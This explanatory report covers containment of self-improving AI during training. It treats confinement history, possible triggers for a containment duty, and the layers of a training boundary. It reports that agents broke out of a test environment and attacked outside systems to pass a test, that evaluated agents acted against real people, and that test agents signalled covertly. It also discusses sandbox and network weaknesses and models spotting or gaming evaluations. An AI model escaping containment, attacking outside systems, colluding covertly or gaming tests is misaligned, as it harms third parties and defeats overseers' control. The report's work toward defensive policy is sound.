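# Containing self-improving AI during training: what a requirement would involve and how it could be tested

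## What containment means and why it is proposed for self-improving AI

Containing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means limiting what it can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Older papers call this boxing or confinement. A proposed policy measure would make this practice mandatory for developers whose AI systems can help build more capable successors. They would have to keep such a system inside a closed training environment (the computers, software, data and tools they use to train and test it) until someone has shown that it is safe to let out.

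Containment is proposed because of concern about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In September 2026 a group of heads of state warned in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards. The policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, went further in his response, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). In October 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came closest to asking for containment. Their letter called for developers to cut models off from outside networks during testing, under independent supervision, according to the Russian technology site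 iXBT (*400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями*, 2026). Yann LeCun, also a prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He attributed the incidents behind the letter to engineering failures and saw no existential threat in them.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

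Developers begin with pretraining. They feed the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. At this stage the model has no tools, and developers use its predictions only to calculate how wrong they were.

That changes with reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To learn software engineering, the model has to run software, so developers give it tools such as a code interpreter, a command line or a browser. A model that uses such tools over many steps is called an agent. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, worked in a similar loop on a research problem, outside training. It proposed designs for quantum circuits,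 received feedback from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds.

The next stage is evaluation, in which staff and outside testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, often in set-ups much like the ones used for training. Then comes internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, and finally release to customers. In practice the stages overlap, because developers evaluate half-trained versions and staff may work with an early version while training continues.

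A model can act on the world well before anyone outside the company has heard of it. From reinforcement learning onward, it issues commands that real computers carry out, and only the way those computers are set up separates a practice task from the internet. In the summer of 2026, agents in a developer's test environment broke out and attacked outside systems. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, they were only trying to pass a test they expected to fail.

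Internal deployment widens the reach again, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. By Anthropic's own account, AI was writing more than four-fifths of the company's new code by May 2026. In November the company announced an experimental rule, also reported by Business Standard, under which it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The rule suggests that the company might otherwise use a new model for such research within those 14 days.

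### Containment and its neighbours

The most important part of the definition is "whatever it tries to do", which means that containment makes no assumption about the system's aims. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) defines containment by what the barriers must prevent: an unsafe system falsifying its tests or the monitoring, gaining more resources, hiding dormant copies of itself in hardware, or hacking other computers. The boundary is the full set of these barriers, technical and human. One layer of it is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which untrusted code or an agent runs.

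Alignment is the effort to shape what a system tries to do. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes techniques for controlling an AI's motivations from techniques for controlling the options available to it, and containment is one of the latter. In principle, a reliably aligned system would need no containment, and containment that never failed would hold a system whatever its aims. Nobody claims to have achieved either, and the proposed measure uses containment to allow time for checking the system's aims.

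Monitoring shows what a system does but does not itself restrict it. Monitoring and containment still depend on each other. Babcock and colleagues discuss tripwires, which watch a running system and shut it down at signs of trouble, but they point out that a system with full control of its hardware might remove them. Internal barriers keep the tripwires out of the system's reach. Monitoring can also miss things. According to the National Law Review, the developer in the summer incident noticed nothing until another AI company, itself a target, began tracking the attack.

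Protecting model weights from theft is an older concern, in which the threat comes from outside. In 2023 the technology news site The Decoder listed the questions that a new safety team at OpenAI meant to answer, including what malicious actors could do with stolen weights. Some security measures help both to prevent theft and to contain a model, but measures designed to stop outsiders may do little against an insider, which is roughly the position of a model in training.

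A shutdown power lets people stop a system that is already misbehaving. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the ability to shut systems down as a practical safety approach in its voluntary risk framework. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, writing in the Mail & Guardian, calls for a "kill switch" that humans can always reach and the system cannot evade. He is right to list it separately from secure training environments, because a switch works only on machines the operator controls and cannot stop a copy that has moved elsewhere.

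Containment differs from a pause in that training continues behind a barrier instead of stopping. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a thorough pause in which factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and make only chips for running approved ones. It suggests this arrangement could last a decade or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something in between. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants the US government to have the power to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wants Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones. That would temporarily limit one kind of work but would not restrict what the model can reach in the meantime.

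The last related term, "regulatory sandbox", shares only a name with the technical sandboxes used for containment. The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a public authority lets companies develop and test new AI products for a limited time, under its supervision and according to an agreed plan. The trial may take place in real-world conditions, with real users, and a product can go through it without any technical barrier around it.

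### Fifty years of trying to confine programs

The problem of containing a program predates any AI that would need containment. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. The paper sorts possible leaks into three kinds. The program can leave data in storage that others can read. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, which can carry a few bits of information even in a restricted format. Or it can use what Lampson called a covert channel, which was never meant for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

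One rule is enough to stop all of this. Lampson called it total isolation: the confined program may call on no other program whatever. He also called it "quite impractical", since a program needs the operating system for almost everything and even innocent-looking requests can leak. So he asked for weaker rules that might be workable:

- Transitivity: if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must run in confinement too.
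- Masking: the customer, and not the program, determines what goes into the legitimate and covert channels.
- Enforcement: the operating system makes the program's behaviour match what the customer specified, even if that means slowing it down.

Where enforcement costs too much, a customer can accept some leakage and cap the rate. Lampson's three-page paper already contains much of the later debate. It treats confinement as a constraint on a program while it runs, not as a property of the program, and the modern definition expresses the same idea with "whatever it tries to do". Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. But he was concerned with stopping information from getting out. An AI agent can also do harm by sending commands, so containing one requires more than preventing leaks.

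Philosophers brought the idea to AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an "Oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its answers can still have wider effects, because people act on them. They studied this design because making a superintelligent system safe in general had proved harder than expected. They reviewed methods for controlling an Oracle and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

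Babcock and colleagues wanted containment that engineers could build, so they divided the problem into seven subproblems. These include working out what the system might attempt and ensuring that one component's failure does not bring down the rest. They also sorted containment measures by how much they would burden the developer. Light containment uses familiar tools that add little burden, such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as redundant live supervision that the developer tests with drills. Heavy containment aims to hold even a superintelligence, for instance by restricting its output to a handful of yes-or-no answers. They expected developers in a race to refuse heavy containment, because whoever adopted it would fall behind.

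Every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They also considered air-gapping, the physical disconnection of computers from outside networks, insufficient on its own because it does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring or the hardware. This limitation is relevant to the scientists' letter of October 2026, which, according to iXBT, makes air-gapping its first priority.

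They ultimately recommended layering several dissimilar mechanisms, with intrusion detection on top, so that a single flaw would not defeat them all. They proposed containment as a temporary measure, "not a long-term solution" but a tool that lets researchers test and develop systems with stronger safety properties. Among more skeptical critics, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge thought confinement impractical in the long run, and others have tried to prove it impossible.

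### The case in five premises

Self-improvement sharpens the case for a boundary because the contained system's main product is another system. The National Law Review reports one laboratory's warning that faults in current models could compound with each generation, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. The same analysis points out that the current system may end up making the most consequential decisions about the next one. The argument for a containment duty then runs through five premises:

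1. Such a system can do serious harm before release.
2. Developers can build a boundary that still allows training and study.
3. Testers can find out whether the boundary holds against the system inside it.
4. Evidence gathered inside can justify letting the system out.
5. A rule can require all this, and outsiders can check it at acceptable cost.

The first premise is the reason to act early, since checks at release would be enough if harm came only from release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

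Both halves of the second premise matter. Lampson's total isolation would satisfy the first half but violate the second, because nobody could train or study a model that exchanges no information with the outside. If no boundary satisfies both, a containment requirement amounts to a ban on training.

The third premise concerns how well the builders know the boundary, as distinct from how strong it is. Babcock and colleagues quote a maxim from computer security that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break. Containment has to hold against the AI inside it, which may be better at breaking security systems than the people who built this one.

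Premise four allows a system to leave containment. Without it, the developer has paid for a system it can never use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, presented a related idea in an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and they want the first threshold to depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Their condition applies to building the next system rather than releasing the current one, but it also assumes that evidence about a model can settle whether to go further.

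The fifth premise turns containment from a good practice into a policy. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit independently. The National Law Review suggests that regulators name prohibited conduct, such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment, and that each firm show how its controls prevent it. The "acceptable cost" in the premise includes losing ground to rivals. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. A rule that bound every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covered.

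## Which systems the requirement would cover

Whoever drafts a containment duty has to decide which AI systems fall under it. "Able to help build more capable successors" will not do as a legal test, because almost every coding assistant at an AI company qualifies. Four cases mark out the range:

- A coding assistant writes parts of a training program when an engineer asks for them.
- An automated search tries out thousands of training settings and keeps the ones that work best.
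- An agent runs a research project for several days, and people review what it produces.
- A model designs and trains its own successor overnight, with nobody involved.

AI companies use coding assistants daily, but none has disclosed a successor that a model built alone.

### Degrees of self-improvement

People in the industry use "recursive self-improvement" for very different parts of this range. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September 2026 that the company was seeing early signs of it. In November, Amodei wrote about full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may soon, and he called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to try. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes both men.

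@IT's Japanese explainer *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* divides AI self-improvement into three stages. At the lowest stage, AI writes code, analyses results and suggests improvements, while people set the goals, check the output and apply the changes. At the middle stage, AI runs the research cycle by proposing a hypothesis, writing and running the experiment, judging the outcome and designing the next experiment. Anthropic came close to this in 2026, when nine copies of Claude worked on alignment research for five days. People chose the research question and the scoring method, and Claude designed the individual experiments. At the top stage, AI also decides what to work on next, and the improved model continues the work.

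Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, instead makes a single distinction, between weak and strong recursion. Weak recursion means that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion means that a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. He sees plenty of weak recursion at AI companies, growing quickly, but almost no evidence of strong recursion.

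In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) pair the think tank RAND's taxonomy of activity relevant to self-improvement with policy options for a range of possible futures. They agree with Ball that AI already does significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They see a security problem even without that autonomy, because research systems inside a developer already have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised one of these systems could subtly influence the models that follow.

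In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, wants a line between routine AI development and true recursive self-improvement. She also asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same model can be an assistant in one set-up and an unsupervised researcher in another, depending on its tools, its permissions and how often a person has to approve its actions.

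Ball thinks the special danger begins when people lose practical control of development, but Sarma and colleagues at RAND find one serious danger as soon as the system has insider access, even if people direct every project. The RAND view suits a containment requirement better, because even a closely supervised research agent can have extensive access.

### Size: training compute and revenue

To turn any of these definitions into a rule, lawmakers need a trigger, which is a measured fact about a system or developer that makes the duty apply. The simplest trigger is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The developer calculates it from its own records of chips and running time, and can estimate it before training starts.

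But the count includes only training compute. A developer can get more research out of a finished model by running more copies of it for longer, which uses inference compute (the computing power that runs a trained model) and leaves the training total unchanged. Ball points out that frontier companies have scaled up inference compute enormously, and that much of what they call AI research now runs on it. A developer could also stay under the threshold by splitting the work into smaller training runs, or by building on a model that somebody else trained, unless the rule adds together the compute used in each.

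Revenue is even easier to measure, since auditors already check the accounts of listed companies. Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, puts the average audit fee at under 0.1 percent of revenue, which he got by having an AI tool analyse regulatory filings. A regulator can use revenue to judge which companies can afford to comply, but revenue doesn't measure anything about the system. A start-up with no product can train a powerful model on investors' money, and a rich company can move the work into a subsidiary with no sales.

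### Capability tests and their limits

Capability tests address the concern about self-improvement more directly. The developer or an outside evaluator gives a model research tasks and scores the results, ideally before anyone uses the model for real work.

These tests tend to leave out people and AI working together. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has devised a measure of when an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR acknowledges a large gap in the study, which covers AI working alone even though the most common arrangement is people and AI working together. The score also depends on the tools and running time that the tester allows, so a developer who wants a low score can get one by restricting them. According to @IT, Amodei worries that an AI could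 itself find the weak points of an evaluation and appear to satisfy it.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model counts as "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It counts as "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines*, Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework reserves its highest security level for systems that could fully automate AI development. An excellent assistant could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold while falling far short of Google DeepMind's highest level.

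### How much of the research AI does

A regulator could also look at how a company divides research between people and AI. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation is uncertain because it relies on only a few months of data.

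A more basic weakness of the index as a trigger is that Anthropic decides what counts as a task and what counts as leading one, and it used its own models to make the ratings. If a high share triggered a burdensome duty, a company could lower the share by adding a human sign-off to each project, or by counting one large AI-led project as a single task among many small human ones. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of automation share by frontier developers, so nobody can yet compare companies.

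Counting code is an easy way to estimate how much AI raises researchers' output, but it can mislead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job. Under every economic model he used, coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is a strong assumption for AI-written code. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

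### The rate of progress

The remaining option is to measure how fast the models are improving. Anthropic's threshold works roughly this way, but it requires AI to be the cause of the speed-up. The policy describes the required speed-up as enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". An earlier version quantified this using effective training compute, which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth in one would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

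Anthropic clarified the phrase in version 3.1 of the policy because readers could take it to mean either a doubling of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity. Productivity can increase much more than progress does, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve.

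METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure such a pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

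METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the interviews and other data, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

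A regulator who tested only public models would have missed part of the acceleration. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

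METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration today, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. If 80 percent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, a simple calculation suggests that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. But both numbers are uncertain enough that the true figure could easily be above or below two.

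### How well the estimate holds up

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR explains that drop by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Under the first explanation, some of the apparent acceleration would be an artefact of the low earlier scores. The index also covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists most of these limits and still considers the central finding significant.

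Ball questions what the figure means. He asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks", and suspects that it is mostly human researchers pursuing goals set by managers. He also objects that ruling out training compute as the cause still leaves inference compute, which has grown. He is right that this matters for how far the acceleration can go, because chips cost money. It is weaker evidence that AI is not the cause, since the inference compute he has in mind runs the assistants that AI researchers use. He also mentions two sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, whose complaints included a lack of rigour, partly due to Anthropic's redactions, and the even faster growth of spending on compute.

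Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are inconclusive. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times as fast with the newest internal model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers put the increase in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains in the past.

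Randomised trials would avoid these problems, and METR has run some. In one, models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the method as now unreliable, because some developers declined to take part in the follow-up study or kept certain work out of it.

### A threshold that the developer measures itself

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had accelerated its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in a private version of the report, and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*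 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

In the first amended version of its share prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it also admitted that it had not always recognised significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

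Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other a company. If a containment duty depended on the company's rate of progress, Anthropic might have to contain Mythos 5.2 along with everything else it uses for research, whereas a duty that depended on each model would not cover Mythos 5.2.

### The four cases

Applying each trigger to the four cases gives some odd results:

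| Trigger | Coding assistant | Automated search over settings | Research agent working for days | Successor trained overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Applies if the underlying model is large | Often misses it, as a search may need no large model | Applies if the underlying model is large | Applies if either model is large |
| Developer revenue | Applies at any large company | Applies at any large company | Applies at any large company | Applies at any large company, but misses a small one |
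| Measured capability | Applies if the same model does well on research tests | Misses it, as the program does one narrow job | Probably applies | Applies if testing comes first |
| Share of research done by AI | Barely counts, as people lead | Depends on whether one counts experiments or decisions | Counts fully | One night hardly changes the share |
| Rate of progress | Applies if assistants speed up the whole company enough | Applies only if the gains are large | Applies if such agents speed up the whole company enough | Applies only once someone has measured the successor |

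A requirement triggered by the rate of progress could cover ordinary coding assistants at Anthropic today, because METR found that assistance accounts for most of AI's contribution. But it would cover a successor trained overnight only after that successor existed, too late to contain its training. A trigger based on the share of research would have a similar delay. Capability tests can be run early enough, but they apply to a model regardless of what its owner uses it for.

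A workable rule would probably need two steps. The first could use compute or revenue to decide which developers have to report. The second could base the containment duty on the system's configuration, in Jackson's sense, meaning which steps in building a model the system can take before a person has to approve the next one. The developer knows this in advance because it sets the permissions. This test would separate the overnight successor from the coding assistant even if the same model did both jobs. The obvious way to cheat would be to have someone click "approve" every hour without following the work.

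### Would a broad definition punish ordinary work?

Ball thinks the debate has drifted from a narrow danger, companies handing AI development over to AI, to suspicion of any use of AI to improve AI. He compares this to the climate movement, which started with carbon emissions and, in his view, came to treat energy use in general as a disease. He argues that banning weak recursion would sacrifice advances in medicine and materials. It would also damage safety, because every frontier developer relies on AI to monitor its agents, strengthen its cybersecurity and do alignment research.

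This argument is strong against a ban but weaker against containment, which would let the assistant keep writing code inside the boundary. Containment would still impose a burden, which would fall on ordinary engineering if the definition were broad, so the objection is relevant to how broad the definition should be.

Waiting for strong recursion is also risky, because AI progress could accelerate substantially before AI research is fully automated. METR (2026) criticized the overall argument of Anthropic's February risk report for missing this possibility. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, seek a middle course. Their *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* argues for preparing now despite substantial uncertainty. A follow-up with colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposes thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe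 risks. It would limit any intervention to activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, which would exclude automated tuning of a small model.

An exemption for safety research might also spare useful work, and Anthropic's 14-day rule on new models already includes one. But Ball notes that alignment research and research into how models work inside can also improve capabilities. A developer could therefore describe much of its ordinary research as safety work, and the description would be partly accurate.

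The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Ball supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, and for the largest companies he also supports embedded evaluators, incident disclosure, rigorous cybersecurity and audits. The hard case is a research agent that works for days under review. Whether its reviewers have practical control depends on how much of the work they understand, which none of the five triggers measures.

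## What the boundary must enclose

A boundary has to cover every contact a research agent has with its developer's systems and staff. An agent that works for days uses a large part of the developer's computer system. It runs code it has just written, starts small training runs, reads from shared storage and may ask other agents for help. At the end it hands its work to people, who put some of it into the next model.

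The most detailed public example is the training environment that OpenAI rebuilt between August and October 2026, after its agents attacked outside systems. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from OpenAI.

### Where the model's code runs

A model only produces text. A separate program picks the commands out of that text, runs them, and returns the output to the model as more text. The innermost layer of the boundary is the sandbox in which those commands run. It protects the computer it runs on by restricting which files, devices and other programs the commands can reach.

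In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger sandboxes for every workload (a job on its research computers) that executes code from a model or another untrusted source. The rule also covers software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. Such software is easy to overlook because it may not run any of the model's code. For example, a model could attack a grading program through a file that the model wrote and the program opens.

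To meet a containment requirement, a developer could start each task with only the files and permissions it needs, and keep a list of them for outsiders to check. Limiting access this way hinders AI research more than it hinders ordinary programming. Making training faster often requires working directly with the chips and the low-level software that drives them, and every device the sandbox exposes is one more thing to attack.

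According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company adds virtual machines to separate each workload from the underlying computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Code that takes over this operating system still can't reach the real machine unless the simulating software has a flaw. Babcock and colleagues found in 2017 that such software does have flaws, and OpenAI's own testers confirmed this in 2026. A requirement could reasonably include fast patching and a ban on high-risk jobs sharing a physical machine with anything else. Reserved machines would waste some capacity by standing idle part of the time, and each virtual machine uses memory of its own.

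### Shared services and the internal network

The jobs on a training cluster, the large group of linked computers on which a developer trains its models, share storage, software libraries and a login system. An agent that compromises one of these shared services may therefore reach jobs that the sandboxes were supposed to keep apart. In August OpenAI removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody is using them.

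OpenAI designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This would make a good standard for a rule because an inspector can check it by picking any component, assuming the AI controls it, and working out what the AI could reach from there. But it is a minimum, since a capable agent may compromise two components in a row.

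OpenAI's guidelines, published on 29 September, go a little further. They recommend test attacks on every service that a model could interact with during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some of the cluster's outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its testers found weaknesses in almost every one of these services. "No internet access" therefore describes only what the model may reach. A containment rule should require a complete list of the remaining connections, with a reason for each.

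Keeping that list up to date would be a big job. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer tried to explain why on X in September, after many people had asked him why the company couldn't just unplug its models. He wrote that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes him as saying that a sandbox alone is not enough.

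### A stored copy of the web

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the company replaced it with what it calls an "offline world", a stored and indexed copy of web content. Agents get search results from the index and see the stored version of any page they open. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) adds that OpenAI also uses simulated online environments. Agents keep their browsers, coding tools and computer-use tools, but nothing they do with these tools should affect a real website.

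This layer mainly protects other people. It also makes the weights harder to steal, although a developer could get much of that benefit by limiting the speed of the connection. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only outbound connection carries one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 93 days, which gives the developer a fair chance of noticing. But sending a 300-byte command to somebody else's server would take less than three milliseconds. A speed limit therefore gives that server's owner almost no protection, which is a strong reason to cut the connection altogether.

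OpenAI says that the live internet is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Searching and reading probably do transfer well from a stored copy, and so does filling in forms on a simulated site. It is harder to practise anything that depends on the outside world answering back:

- following events that happened after the copy was made;
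- writing to strangers and dealing with what they reply;
- coping with sites that block automated visitors or change without notice;
- using real accounts, where a mistake costs somebody money.

A developer can simulate all of these, but a simulation contains only the obstacles its builders thought of. These omissions matter commercially because OpenAI sells agents, such as Dots, that browse the web and use apps for customers. UNN, citing TechCrunch, reports that nobody yet knows how well the stored web works compared with the real one. OpenAI intends to keep training offline until its other safeguards "justify broader internet access", but in Engadget's report it doesn't say what improvement would be enough.

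An AI system that does AI research would lose less from working offline than a browsing agent would, because it works mostly with code, papers, data and chips, all of which a developer can keep inside the boundary. Staff would have to check new papers and software before bringing them in, which would cause some delay but hardly stop the work. For the systems that a containment duty mainly concerns, working offline is therefore more practical than the general debate suggests.

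A stored web could also distort tests of how a model behaves. In its September guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track whether models recognise that someone is testing them. A web where every page dates from the same month might reveal the test, so good behaviour there would be weaker evidence about behaviour on the real internet.

### What testers lose offline

Removing internet access weakens tests of hacking ability most, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had allowed it. In one exercise, AISI compared two cyber ranges, or practice networks for attackers, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. It kept the agents in virtual machines, away from the rest of its own infrastructure, but deliberately gave them the open internet to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. This protected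 the institute but not the outside world, and in a small number of runs agents acted against real people.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. It could then resume most of its evaluation work, and it regards the changes as one phase of a longer effort.

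AISI describes tighter controls on internet access, whereas OpenAI has removed it from frontier training. The difference makes sense, because a model can learn to program from stored pages, but a test without an attacker's normal tools may underestimate the model. If a regulator used the result to decide whether the containment duty applied, it could wrongly exempt the model. A rule could allow supervised exceptions for such tests, but they would need the strongest protection because they would involve the most capable models attempting the most dangerous tasks.

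Anthropic started restricting live internet access for its newest models about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* also calls Anthropic's change a restriction, a weaker term than OpenAI's "no internet access". Still, both companies tightened the same part of the boundary within a month, so at least some developers consider the loss of access tolerable.

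### Links between agents

Several agents can be harder to contain than one, because an agent that finds a weakness can tell the others. Communication also spoils checks in which one model reviews another's work, because the reviewer is useful only if it judges independently. OpenAI now limits communication to authorised agents. To show compliance, a developer would need a list of permitted links and a record of the messages sent over them. The record should be stored where no agent can edit it, and OpenAI's September guidelines suggest write-once storage for agent transcripts.

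Such limits remove one attraction of automated research, which is that a developer can run many copies of a model on a problem and let them pool their findings. A developer could still let a team of agents communicate with each other and treat the whole team as one contained system. It would then have to assume that any information available to one agent is available to all of them.

This layer will also leak a little under any rules, because agents that share hardware can signal to each other through covert channels of the kind Lampson described. Engadget reports that OpenAI's test agents found one. OpenAI responded by adding checks for attempted collaboration to its monitoring. A developer can reduce the problem further by giving agents separate hardware, which again means paying for machines that are sometimes idle.

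### The staff who run the system

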